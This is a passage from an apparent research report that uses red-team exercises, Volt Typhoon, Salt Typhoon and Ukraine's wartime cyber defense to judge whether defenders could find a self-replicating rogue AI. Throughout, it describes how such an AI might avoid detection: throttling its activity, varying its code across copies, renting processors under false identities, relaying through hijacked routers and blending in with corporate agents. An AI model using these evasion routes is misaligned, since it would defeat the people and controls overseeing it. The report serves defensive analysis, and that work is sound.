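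This result depends heavily on the strong assumption that each foothold is found or missed independently. If the 100 footholds were so alike that one search would find either all of them or none, the probability that any survived the 30 days would fall from 0.994 to 0.05. The intruder would do even worse if defenders had a separate chance of finding each foothold and finding one exposed the rest, because it would then lose them all at the first discovery, within hours in this example. Adding footholds that are alike can therefore put an intruder in greater danger, even though adding varied ones makes it safer.

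The red team at the federal agency had deliberately made its programs different from one another. When the defenders identified one, they wrote a rule to find others that behaved similarly. The rule found several more, but none from the other six families of remote-control software the team was using. If 100 footholds belonged to seven such families, and defenders found or missed each family as a whole, the probability that at least one family survived would be about 0.30. Rules based on what every intruder must do, such as creating a new service on a server, should link more of the footholds together than rules based on a particular file. CISA also recommends them because an intruder can easily change a file name.

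The infrastructure company's experience shows that defenders can find an intruder without removing it. After CISA told the company about the weakness the team had used, its defenders found much of the intrusion and, over several weeks, cut the team back to four machines. From there the team rebuilt its position and still reached some of the sensitive systems it was after. The two sides then agreed that the defenders would watch without interfering, so nobody knows whether they would have cleared the last four machines. The defenders did slow the team down, which counts in favor of the wartime argument.

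At the federal agency, system administrators noticed something odd, which may even have helped the intruders. The administrators began searching for files and recording network traffic on machines that the team controlled. The team watched them, then reinstalled its software in a different place with a different outside address. The administrators investigated for weeks without the agency's security center knowing. Other staff discussed their investigations through network accounts that the team had taken over.

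For this reason, the usual advice is to find out how far an intruder has spread before trying to remove it. After the SolarWinds attack, CISA told agencies to first establish the full scope of the intrusion, including every system that relied on the compromised identity services, and then remove the attackers from agency networks and the cloud. The steps included disconnecting the organization from the internet for three to five days, according to a summary by SoS-VO, an online community for security research. CISA warned leaders that full eviction would be "costly, highly challenging, and complex". In 2025, CISA released a free tool for planning evictions. Jermaine Roebuck, the agency's associate director for threat hunting, told MeriTalk that organizations had struggled for years to choose the right steps and put them in the right order.

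A country at war might find these steps harder to take. An electricity company under attack may be unable to go offline for several days, and an intelligence service may want to leave a spy in place to learn what the spy is after. CISA suggests that defenders who do not want to alert an intruder can quietly reduce the privileges of the accounts the intruder uses. Waiting may be sensible with a human spy, but an AI that can copy itself might use the time to spread.

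### When the intruder is software

A program attacking on its own differs from a human team mainly in speed, numbers and what it needs to live on.

A rogue AI has a speed advantage wherever defenders depend on people. The federal agency took more than two weeks to install an available patch after the red team reported the hole, long enough for hundreds of replications at the pace Air and colleagues measured. CISA says investigations in large organizations can take several months. A rogue AI could also do what the red team did when the administrators came close, but within minutes and on many machines at once. However, hundreds of logins in a minute are easy to flag, and an AI that slows down to look like an employee gives up much of its speed advantage.

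A rogue AI can slow down more easily than a human team, which draws salaries and answers to superiors who want results. If somebody else pays for its processors, the AI can wait for months. A human team's working hours may also reveal its time zone, but software needs no sleep, so it can keep to the victim's office hours wherever it is running. It also does not have to travel or meet anyone, so police lose some of the chances they have to catch human agents.

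A thousand copies of one model might choose the same tools and make the same mistakes, so a rule based on their behavior could expose many of them together. But the worm that Guan and colleagues tested chose its attacks to suit each machine, and a capable model could write different software for each copy. Nobody has measured how similar the traces of such copies would be on a defended network, though that similarity could determine whether catching one copy leads defenders to the others.

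An AI that brings its own weights also has to move a large model, which a human hacker does not. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size that made the three-hop chain in the tests by Air and colleagues, takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is nearly seven times the traffic that the federal agency failed to notice in an afternoon, so a company that monitored its outgoing and internal traffic properly would have a fair chance of seeing the transfer. The copy then needs powerful processors, and heavy use of them is hard to explain. Segmentation could help too. In the worm experiment, small devices connected to the model to query it, and a company could block most such connections without inconveniencing anybody.

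Identity checks may be weaker against software. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that a software agent might log in with a single digital key where a person would need a second proof of identity, and that an intruder might steal the key or trick the agent into acting for the intruder. CISA adds that automated accounts often have more privileges than they need. But an ordinary automated account should be predictable. A backup program, for example, runs at a set hour and connects to a known list of machines, so anything else it does is suspicious. AI agents doing open-ended work for a company have no such routine, and the more of them the company uses, the easier it would be for a rogue agent to pass as one of its own.

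The SolarWinds remedy, disconnecting the network from the internet, would also work differently against a rogue AI. Disconnection cuts human hackers off from the programs they have left inside, which then receive no instructions. A rogue AI running on one of the victim's own servers would lose contact with its copies elsewhere but could keep operating inside the disconnected network. To remove it, defenders would also have to find every machine there that could run the model and shut down or wipe each one.

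## What did the discovery of Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon show about finding hidden intruders?

American defenders have spent years hunting two Chinese hacking groups that try to stay hidden. Volt Typhoon breaks into power, water, transport and communications networks, and US agencies believe it is preparing to disrupt them in a war. Salt Typhoon breaks into telephone companies to spy on their customers. Rivalry between the US and China explains much of both the break-ins and the hunting, so the two cases are a fair test of whether defenders find hidden intruders sooner when international tension is high.

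### Volt Typhoon

The public first heard of Volt Typhoon on May 24, 2023. Microsoft (2023) reported that the group had been active since mid-2021 and that its victims were in industries from shipping to education, in Guam, a Pacific island with important US bases, and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. The same day, the security agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warned in a joint advisory that the group relied on living off the land (summarized in Lostri, 2023).

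In the cases Microsoft described, the hackers came in through an internet-facing Fortinet security device. They took any login details it held for an account on the network behind it and tried them on other machines. They rarely installed malicious programs, and typed their commands by hand. In most cases they returned by signing in with a valid name and password, connecting through hacked home and small-office routers to hide their location. A victim who checked would have seen successful logins from unfamiliar addresses.

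A Windows network usually keeps its users' names and scrambled passwords in a database on a central server. Volt Typhoon's hackers often copied this database and probably worked out the passwords on their own computers, which could let them sign in as almost anyone. In February 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory written with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies, described one victim from which the hackers had probably taken the database three times in four years. Repeating the theft kept their passwords current. They did very little between thefts, and they deleted selected log entries. In some cases they may also have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours.

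Many organizations had no baseline of normal activity for spotting these habits, so CISA advised hunters to look for the theft of the database. Copying it can leave entries in a log that machines keep longer than their security logs, so hunters may still find evidence of the theft after the security logs are gone. An AI that stole the database in the same way could leave the same entries.

In the advisory, the US agencies also reported indications that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. That would put the earliest entries in early 2019 or before, more than two years before the date Microsoft had given. Microsoft had acknowledged that it could not see parts of the group's activity. The five-year figure is the best known about the campaign, but the agencies did not say how many victims it applied to, so it is a minimum for the longest intrusions,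 not a typical duration.

At one water utility, the hackers spent nine months moving from a file server to the central password server and on to a machine next to the industrial controls. Saved login sessions on that machine could have given them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. CISA believes they were preparing for sabotage.

### The utility in Littleton

On a Friday in November 2023, the FBI called Nick Lawler, who runs the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. He thought the call was a scam. According to Jessica Lyons, who interviewed him for The Register, he hung up and called the FBI's Boston office, where the same agent answered. The utility serves about 15,000 people in two towns. It was one of about 200 victims on the FBI's list, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities.

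Accounts disagree about who first noticed the intruders. Lyons credits sensors that the security company Dragos had installed that August under a government-funded program, which picked up traffic to China. The power association says the FBI called first, and the sensors then confirmed the intrusion and traced where the hackers went. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* fits the association's version better, because it says the discovery was the reason for speeding up an installation already under way. The utility most likely learned about the intrusion from outside and then used its own sensors to find out how bad it was.

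The hackers entered through a Fortinet firewall with a known flaw. Fortinet released a fix in December 2022, but Littleton's network contractor had not installed it by August 2023. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* dates the entry to February 2023, so installing the fix promptly would probably have kept them out.

SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* popularized the figure of 300 days, which does not appear in Dragos's case study. The figure is plausible for the hackers' whole stay, since they arrived in February and were gone about a week before Christmas, roughly 293 to 320 days later. MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack* describes them as undetected for over 300 days. That is slightly too long if the February date is right, because the FBI called on the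 Friday before Thanksgiving week, at most 289 days after they arrived.

For the last month, the government knew about the intruders but left them there to study them. Federal agents installed their own sensors and asked Lawler not to close the hole. Lawler agreed but was uneasy, because anyone else could have used the same hole. A rogue AI could also have used it.

It is unclear how much network segmentation helped. MITRE's summary credits it with keeping the hackers out of the industrial controls. But the power association describes a flat network where anyone with an administrator's password could go anywhere, and Dragos lists among the utility's problems that office and industrial traffic shared one network. Dragos found the hackers moving close to the controls. The hackers also took data on operating procedures and the grid's layout. Lawler said that nothing in the substation was compromised,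 but the hackers may not have tried to go further.

Littleton then rebuilt its network from scratch, with CISA's help, to avoid copying a hidden backdoor into the new one. It also isolated important parts of the new network from each other. Government testers attacked the network for three weeks the next summer and found that the defenses worked. The rebuilding is good evidence for the wartime argument, since it would have removed a rogue AI from those servers even if nobody had suspected one. But few small utilities can count on the same help. The program that paid for Littleton's sensors had funded projects at 32 utilities by early 2025, and the United States has about 2,000 publicly owned ones.

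### Taking down the routers

Volt Typhoon had been hiding behind a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that were mostly old routers. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the hackers' program from hundreds of these routers in the United States and blocked the routers from communicating with the botnet. The Justice Department acknowledged in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* that the block was temporary. Restarting a router would undo it, and most of the routers were so old that their makers no longer fixed flaws in them.

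The operation did not stop the group. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reported that the hackers had been reaching their targets through short-lived chains of hacked devices since late 2023, and relied on them more after the FBI's operation. They could build a new chain in less than two minutes, and an average session lasted about four hours. Researchers at the telecom company Lumen discovered the chains and call them Silent Train. The company alerted hundreds of victims during three years of tracking (Lumen, *Silent Train*, 2026). Michael Horka, its lead researcher, said the chains were hard to disrupt "because there isn't one network to take down".

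*Silent Train* (Zetter 2026) adds that the hackers use each chain only once, to enter one target, and then discard it. They often stay inside for only hours or minutes and erase their tracks before leaving. Dwell time means little against such an intruder. A hunter who searches the network on Tuesday may find nothing because the hackers left on Monday, and they can come back on Friday with a password that still works. To keep them out, the victim needs less to delete programs than to change every password and close the hole, which is why CISA tells victims to assume that the hackers have everybody's password.

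Volt Typhoon was still active in late 2026 (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cited unnamed sources who said the campaign had also affected Energy Department facilities. Other Chinese groups hide in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) mentions one botnet that had infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide. A rogue AI looking for relays would find the same neglected routers, since governments have not found a way to make their owners replace them.

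### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon's break-ins at telephone companies became public in the autumn of 2024. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the hackers breached at least nine US providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, the company that tracked Volt Typhoon for three years. The hackers targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

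Salt Typhoon's hackers worked mainly through routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. CISA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*, a joint advisory from August 2025, describes hackers who take over telephone companies' large backbone routers and the smaller ones where customers connect, then use trusted connections to get into other networks. According to MeriTalk, the hackers exploited known flaws, changed the lists that determine who may connect, and sent data out through covert tunnels. The advisory covers several overlapping groups, so some of the methods it describes may not be Salt Typhoon's.

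The hackers also reached the systems that telephone companies use for wiretaps. US law requires the companies to be able to intercept a customer's communications when a court orders it (lawful intercept). In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that the hackers had copied some information covered by such orders. *Inside Salt Typhoon*, a report by DomainTools, a company that sells data on hackers, also lists lawful-intercept data among the group's targets. This information could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI was watching, or show a rogue AI whether investigators were asking about the accounts or people it depended on. A state that expands surveillance to catch spies therefore has to guard the surveillance system unusually well.

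Hunting on federal networks helped expose the Salt Typhoon campaign. In January 2025 Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said the agency's hunters had detected the hackers there before anyone knew them as Salt Typhoon. The detection helped investigators reach servers the hackers were renting, which led them to the wider campaign. This is close to what the wartime argument predicts, since a search in one place led to victims elsewhere. However, CISA at first treated the activity as a separate campaign, and finding the hackers on federal computers did not immediately reveal that they were also in the telephone network.

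T-Mobile had the best result among the large companies. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that T-Mobile's security team spent months in 2024 searching for suspicious activity. When the team found a compromised machine at a data center in Washington state, the head of security and three colleagues went there and cut the machine's cable. T-Mobile largely avoided a wide breach because it found the intruders early.

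Other victims did worse. A June 2025 Department of Homeland Security memo described an extensive compromise of one state's Army National Guard network that lasted from March to December 2024. The hackers collected network diagrams and data exchanged with Guard units in every other state. Guard units in some states help defend local government networks, so the theft may have exposed those defenders too.

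Nobody could say with confidence that the hackers were gone. In December 2024, Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the agency could not be certain the hackers had been removed because it still did not know the scope of the intrusion. Later that month, AT&T and Verizon said they no longer saw the hackers in their networks, which is weaker than saying that none remained. By August 2026, SC Media was putting the number of compromised companies in the hundreds.

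Supplier bans left gaps too. US regulators had barred China's state-owned telephone companies from offering service in the United States, but a House investigation found that three of them still had equipment, data center space and network connections there, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This doesn't prove that the company helped the hackers, because internet traffic crosses many networks.

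### Rivalry did not keep the government's attention

The U.S. government's record on tightening security after the discovery of Chinese spies in the telephone network is mixed. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major hacks, had begun an inquiry into Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025, which ended the inquiry before the board could report. Companies and threat hunters therefore never got the board's public account of how the hackers got in and why so many victims failed to notice, which would have helped them against other intruders using the same openings.

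In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, ruled that the wiretapping law already required them to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November, though rivalry with China had not eased. Its new leadership considered the ruling unlawful and preferred voluntary commitments from the companies.

The government also had a warning in June 2022, when a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks. Gallagher reports that CISA withheld it from the public for four years and resisted pressure from Congress to release it. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. His claim is probably too strong, because former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used one of the weaknesses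 in the report, an old signaling system called SS7, only for early reconnaissance and not to get in. Standards broad enough to cover unpatched routers might still have helped.

So rivalry is better at starting searches for intruders than at getting the weaknesses they find fixed. A search needs a few hundred skilled people and an agency with a reason to send them. Securing the telephone network requires spending by companies that may not be harmed by the spying themselves, and a threat from China has not always been enough to make them do it. A search for Chinese hackers might miss a rogue AI, but an updated router would obstruct it regardless of whom anyone was looking for.

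Without the rivalry with China, Littleton might never have heard from the FBI. The utility had no counterintelligence staff, its contractor had missed a security fix, and Volt Typhoon did nothing that customers would notice. Ordinary thieves would probably have revealed themselves by demanding money. The government searched for Volt Typhoon only because of what it might do in a war. An AI that took a little computing power and stayed quiet would also be hard to notice, and the government would have to see it as an enemy before searching for it.

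### Intruders nobody has found

Data on dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network, come only from intruders who were caught and leave out those still hidden. Logs also expire, so investigators can often say only that an intruder has been present since at least a certain date. Both problems make stays look shorter than they are. The true average could be much longer than the published cases suggest, although the cases that reach the news also tend to be the most alarming.

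At a 2024 US House hearing on Volt Typhoon, a lawmaker said that nobody knew the full extent of the campaign. US officials told The Record that any count of victims was probably too low, and Horka warned that Lumen's observations were not a complete count. In August 2026, *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) reported on a Chinese operation that had gone undetected for more than eight years, despite five years of growing alarm about Chinese hackers. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026), which apparently describes the same operation, lists the Energy Department and power companies among the targets.

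Governments could estimate what they are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Two teams of hunters can do the same with victims. If one team finds *n₁* victims, the other finds *n₂* and *m* appear on both lists, the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *n₁* × *n₂* ÷ *m*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the FBI's list had 200 victims, a company's list had 300, and 60 names were on both. The estimated total would be 1,000 victims, of which the two teams had found 440 and missed 560. If 150 names were on both lists, the estimate would fall to 400, and the teams would have missed only 50.

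The method assumes that the lists are independent and that all victims are equally easy to find, but neither assumption holds here. The FBI and the telephone companies share tips, and both are likely to find the careless intrusions first. Those errors increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, so it would be more useful as a minimum. Nobody has published the overlap between the government's list and Lumen's. The calculation would also cover only Volt Typhoon's victims, because neither team was recording the victims of other intruders.

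### How far the hackers resemble an AI

Volt Typhoon's methods would suit a rogue AI. The hackers chose some small organizations with weak security, used passwords instead of malicious programs, and waited patiently. None of this requires a human body or a government's secret equipment. Much of it depends on patience and careful reading of system logs and manuals, which AI agents are capable of.

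The resemblance is weaker if the AI has to run on the victim's machines. Volt Typhoon's operators worked from elsewhere, so they could enter a network for four hours, erase their tracks and leave nothing running. A model has to keep processors busy for as long as it works, which is much easier to notice than a stolen password that nobody is using. An AI that rented its processors, honestly or under a false name, would not have this problem and could use hacked networks as Volt Typhoon does. The Chinese cases are a fairly close guide to that kind of AI, and they suggest that its intrusions would be hard to find.

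Another difference is that the hackers had a safe home country, while an AI has no country of its own. When the FBI cleared the routers, the hackers lost some tools but remained out of reach in China, where they could prepare new ones. Any copies of an AI that survived a takedown would need to be on computers whose owner did not notice them, or in a country whose government would not cooperate with the investigators. Governments are more likely to refuse when states are hostile to each other, so the rivalry that leads states to fund the search could also give a rogue AI somewhere to run.

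Investigators also had a good idea of what Volt Typhoon wanted. Its victims clustered around Hawaii, California and Texas, which have important military bases and communications links, and anyone thinking about a war over Taiwan could guess which organizations to check next. Investigators would have no such clue for a rogue AI that only needed processors. To find it, they would have to start from a list of places with suitable computers, which no agency had a reason to compile while looking for Chinese hackers.

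## What has full-scale war done to cyber defense in Ukraine?

Russia's full-scale invasion, which began on February 24, 2022, has given Ukraine's cyber defenders more practice than almost anyone else. Microsoft's 2026 ranking puts Ukraine third in the world for cyberattacks, behind the United States and Israel (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is third in world for cyberattacks after US and Israel*). If constant attack makes a country's computers hard to hide in, the effect should be visible in Ukraine. So far, its defenders have become very good at restoring services and quick to block hostile servers once they find them, but they have often missed patient intruders until the intruders did damage.

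### What Ukraine had in place

Ukraine had years of experience with cyberattacks before the invasion. On December 23, 2015, hackers opened the breakers at more than 50 electrical substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. CyOTE (2025), a case study from a US program for protecting industrial equipment, traces the groundwork to May 2014, when deceptive emails probably got the hackers into the power companies' networks. A year after the blackout, Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, cut power to part of Kyiv with a program called Industroyer. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said in 2022 that the Russians had been "constantly training us, drilling us" since 2014, as quoted in The Digital Insider's *Russia's Sandworm hackers attempted a third blackout in Ukraine*.

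In December 2021, as Russian troops gathered at the border, US Cyber Command sent a team to hunt for intruders on Ukrainian networks. Hunting before a war can remove footholds that the enemy plans to use on the first day. The help continued after the invasion. WHDH's *Ukraine says potent Russian hack against power grid thwarted* lists Cyber Command among the foreigners who helped Ukraine identify intrusions, and says attackers were hard to remove from government, power and telephone networks.

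Ukraine also used to require government data to stay on servers inside the country. On February 17, 2022, a week before the invasion, parliament allowed agencies to move it to commercial clouds abroad. After the move, a missile that hit a server room in Kyiv destroyed only one copy. A hacker who wiped the servers there would also have destroyed only one copy, unless his stolen passwords opened the cloud account too. The move protected data from destruction more than from theft, because anyone with a valid password can read a cloud account from anywhere. It would obstruct a rogue AI mainly if the cloud company's security staff were better than the ministry's at noticing odd behavior.

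Backup communications were the other main precaution. Terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, began arriving within days of the invasion, so an attacker had to disable two systems at once to cut off a headquarters. A backup connection helps against an enemy trying to cut communications, but it might also help a rogue AI stay connected.

### The attacks

The first big test came as the invasion began, when hackers attacked a satellite internet network. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how they used a misconfigured remote-access device to enter the network's management side, moved to the segment that controlled customers' modems, and sent ordinary management commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The attack disconnected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*,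 from CCDCOE, a cyber defense center linked to NATO, reports that the Ukrainian military and government agencies used some of the modems.

Viasat largely stabilized the network within hours and fully stabilized it within days. By the end of March, it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. Segmentation failed to keep the hackers away from the controls, but it limited the damage. The hackers reached one consumer section of the network, and Viasat's direct government customers on the same satellite stayed online.

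Six weeks later the defenders had their best-known success. Sandworm had prepared a new version of Industroyer to black out a region where more than two million people live. *Industroyer2* (2022), by the Slovak security company ESET, reconstructs the plan. At 16:10 UTC on April 8, Industroyer would send commands to the substations, and ten minutes later another program would wipe the machine Industroyer had run on. Other wipers were meant to keep the operators from regaining control. One of them came with a simple worm that tried a list of passwords on every machine it could reach. ESET had found an earlier version of one wiper in a Ukrainian bank three weeks before, so at least part of the toolkit was familiar.

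CERT-UA, Ukraine's national incident response team, stopped the attack with help from ESET and Microsoft. But the hackers had been inside the power company since at least February, according to Help Net Security's *Sandworm hackers tried (and failed) to disrupt Ukraine's power grid* (2022), and ESET could not work out how they had got in or how they had reached the industrial network. Zhora called the defenders "very lucky" to have responded in time. The extent of the success is disputed. CERT-UA had stated in an earlier advisory that the hackers temporarily switched off nine substations. Zhora called that advisory preliminary and stood by his account, according to CyberScoop's *Russian hackers thwarted in attempt to take out electrical grid, Ukrainians say*.

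In October 2022 Sandworm succeeded elsewhere. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), who investigated for the security company Mandiant, found in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* that the hackers had been inside the victim's network since June or earlier and might have had access to its control system for up to three months. On October 10, as missiles were hitting the same city, the hackers caused a power outage, probably by using a tool that came with the control software to open the circuit breakers. The victim's outdated version of the software accepted such commands by default, a feature the maker had turned off in new versions in 2014.

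Ukraine's largest telephone company, Kyivstar, had a worse failure. On December 12, 2023, hackers wiped thousands of its virtual servers and computers and cut off about 24 million users. Cash machines stopped working, and air-raid sirens malfunctioned in some regions. Illia Vitiuk, who headed cybersecurity at the SSU, Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been inside since at least May and had probably had full access since November. In the interview, published in BusinessWorld as *Russian hackers were inside Ukraine telecoms giant for months* (2024), he pointed out that Kyivstar was wealthy and had invested a lot in security.

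Kyivstar had restored all its services by December 20. The SSU also helped it fend off further attacks, which Vitiuk thought were meant to keep customers disconnected until the extra traffic overloaded the other operators. The recovery was impressive, but detection was poor, since the hackers had been inside the network for more than six months and were discovered only when they destroyed it.

Vitiuk mentioned another telephone company that Sandworm had broken into about a year earlier. The SSU noticed because the agency was itself inside Russian systems. A rogue AI would have no ministry or barracks to spy on, but investigators who seized one of its machines might learn something about the others.

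On December 19, 2024, a cyberattack took down the justice ministry's registers, including those for births, marriages and property, and disrupted ordinary legal business for weeks. Another attack hit the railway on March 23, 2025. *Russian Cyber Operations*, from the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection of Ukraine, attributes the railway attack to Sandworm and reports that the trains kept running while ticket sales had to go offline. The hackers had tailored their programs to the railway's network, so they must have known a good deal about it beforehand.

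For four of the attacks on Ukrainian companies, investigators have published enough to estimate how long the hackers were inside before they acted.

| Target | Stay before the attack | How the stay ended |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies, December 2015 | Probably about 19 months | The hackers cut the power |
| Power company, April 2022 | At least 5 weeks | Defenders caught the attack in progress |
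| Power company, October 2022 | At least 3 months | The hackers cut the power |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | At least 6 months | The hackers wiped the network |

The shorter wartime stays, compared with the one before the 2015 blackout, are weak evidence that defenders got better at finding intruders. Most of the figures are minimums, and Sandworm was in more of a hurry once the war had started. The known cases also overrepresent the hackers' successes, because intruders removed in the first week rarely make the news. The State Service says Sandworm's front groups used to boast online of their destructive attacks but claimed only one in the first half of 2025, a breach of eight small internet providers. It thinks this is probably because defenders stopped most of the others in time.

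### What the incident counts can tell

CERT-UA handled 2,541 incidents in 2023 and 4,315 in 2024, according to 112.ua's *Cyber Threats in Ukraine*. dev.ua's *In 2025, the number of hostile cyberattacks increased by 37%* (2026) gives 5,927 for 2025. Either the attacks multiplied or CERT-UA got better at seeing them. The number of recorded incidents is

*R* = *A* × *d*,

where *A* is the number of attacks and *d* is the share that somebody notices and reports. The whole rise between 2024 and 2025 could have happened without one additional attack if *d* had gone from 50% to about 69%. It could equally have happened with no improvement in detection if there had been 37% more attacks.

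CERT-UA thinks both attacks and detection have increased, and there is some independent support for each. The State Cyber Protection Centre's *The Cyber Incident Response Operations Centre has published its annual report* (2026) describes how sensors in the networks of government bodies and important companies send signs of suspicious activity to a central team around the clock. Employees have also become more suspicious of odd emails and pass them to specialists, and each email can add to the incident count. As for attacks, an official quoted by dev.ua said that the number of hacker groups had grown.

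The half-year figures are more informative because CERT-UA grades its incidents by severity. The figures for 2025 come from *Russian Cyber Operations* and its successor, the State Service's *Cyber Threats*. The latest total comes from *На 10% зросла кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів в першому півріччі* (2026), published in the Ukrainian computer magazine Компьютерное Обозрение.

| Half-year | All incidents | Critical | High |
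|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 2,575 | 1 | 10 |
| January to June 2025 | 3,018 | 1 | 6 |
| July to December 2025 | 2,909 | 0 | 5 |
| January to June 2026 | 3,309 | not available | not available |

Serious incidents fell from 11 to 5 while the total rose, as one would expect if defenders were catching more attacks early. But the numbers are small, and CERT-UA grades the incidents itself. Compromised systems, however, rose from 2.4% of incidents in late 2024 (about 62 cases) to 4.5% in early 2026 (about 149). Better sensors might also explain this increase, but it does not suggest that Ukrainian systems have become harder to break into.

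Other agencies count attacks differently. Vitiuk said the SSU had thwarted more than 4,500 major attacks in 2023, and ArmyInform's *In 2025, SSU Cyber Specialists Repelled More Than 3,000 Enemy Cyberattacks* (2026) reports a little over 3,000 for 2025. The SSU's number fell by about a third while CERT-UA's more than doubled. CERT-UA's statistics show a drop in attacks on the military, but the agency warns that this is misleading because the armed forces handle many of their own incidents.

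These totals leave out undetected intruders. It would be more useful to measure each year how long a red team could stay hidden in the same networks.

### How much of this was the war?

Ukraine's defenders owe some of their success to causes other than the war. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for the electricity sector's resilience. The power system already had a lot of spare capacity, the government and the companies had prepared before the invasion, foreign donors sent equipment, and repair crews became much better at restoring what Russia destroyed. Only the crews' improvement is clearly a product of the fighting.

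The preparations support the distinction between mobilization and war. The American hunting team and the cloud law both came before the invasion, when Ukraine expected an attack but still had electricity, staff and quiet offices. The war itself probably made employees more careful and agencies quicker, but it also made defense harder. Sandworm timed some operations to coincide with missile and drone raids, when defenders could not respond quickly. Power companies also had to keep their technicians out of the army, and Jermalavičius and colleagues recommend that other countries plan for this in advance.

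Much of the expertise came from abroad. ESET and Microsoft helped Ukraine respond to the April 2022 attack, and the British government paid for Mandiant's work on the October one. All three could help because their own countries were at peace. If a rogue AI were spreading through many countries at once, each would want the same few companies for itself. Ukraine's experience may therefore overstate how well a country would cope with such an AI.

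Russia's own decisions also helped. When the hackers wrecked Kyivstar, they lost access that would have let them locate phones and read text messages, and they did it on a day when Russia had no large missile strike to accompany the attack. Vitiuk had no good explanation for the date. "Maybe some colonel wanted to become a general," he said. Proska and colleagues also noticed that Sandworm's attacks on power systems had become simpler since 2016, probably because the hackers had to work faster during the war. Haste and ambition make human intruders easier to catch, but an AI might not have either.

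### Recovery or exclusion?

Ukraine's main achievement has been restoring services quickly after attacks. It has been less successful at keeping intruders out or removing them. Fast recovery helps a great deal against Russia, because months of work by the attacker achieve little if a blackout lasts hours and a telephone network is back in eight days. It helps much less against a rogue AI that wants to stay hidden, because there is no outage to prompt a response.

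Wartime practice in recovering from attacks does help indirectly. Few organizations would rebuild a network from scratch on suspicion alone, as Littleton did. One that has already sold train tickets offline, or restored its servers from backups, knows it can manage a rebuild. A country with many such organizations could act on weaker evidence of an intruder, provided their backups were clean.

Ukraine has become better at excluding intruders in some respects. By 2025, servers that hackers used to control their programs were usually blocked within a few hours of CERT-UA discovering them. Some hackers responded with programs that copied files or passwords and did not try to stay, a tactic the State Service calls "Steal & Go". This tactic would suit an AI that wanted credentials, but not one that needed to keep using the victim's processors. Blocking within hours would be a serious obstacle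 to the second kind of AI if it depended on an outside server and somebody had found that server.

In the second half of 2025 the hackers shifted back toward seeking lasting access. They often used legitimate remote-access services, and they returned to networks they had already broken into to see whether the old passwords and flaws still worked. According to the State Service, these did still work in some cases, where the victim had restored its systems without removing the cause of the first break-in. Pressure to recover quickly can lead an organization to skip that step.

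In a much more successful investigation, after an attack on an important facility, CERT-UA's investigators had the stolen passwords changed and then watched for anyone who tried the old ones. Failed logins came from a range of Ukrainian addresses belonging to hijacked network devices that Sandworm was using as relays. By monitoring the devices' traffic, the investigators could find more relays and possible victims. A rogue AI that tried its old passwords again would expose its relays in the same way, and if many copies shared relays, one copy's failed logins could lead investigators to others.

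After three and a half years of full-scale war, some Ukrainian organizations, especially local governments, were still easy targets for intruders, whether human or AI. From July 2025, one group broke into local governments' computers through remote-login pages open to the internet and encrypted their files. In October, another group used a flawed document server to do the same kind of damage, in a campaign that had already hit Portugal, Croatia, Turkey and North America. Many Ukrainian organizations were still running email software with a flaw known since 2023. Local authorities accounted for 2,115 of the incidents in 2025, more than a third of the total and more than any other sector.

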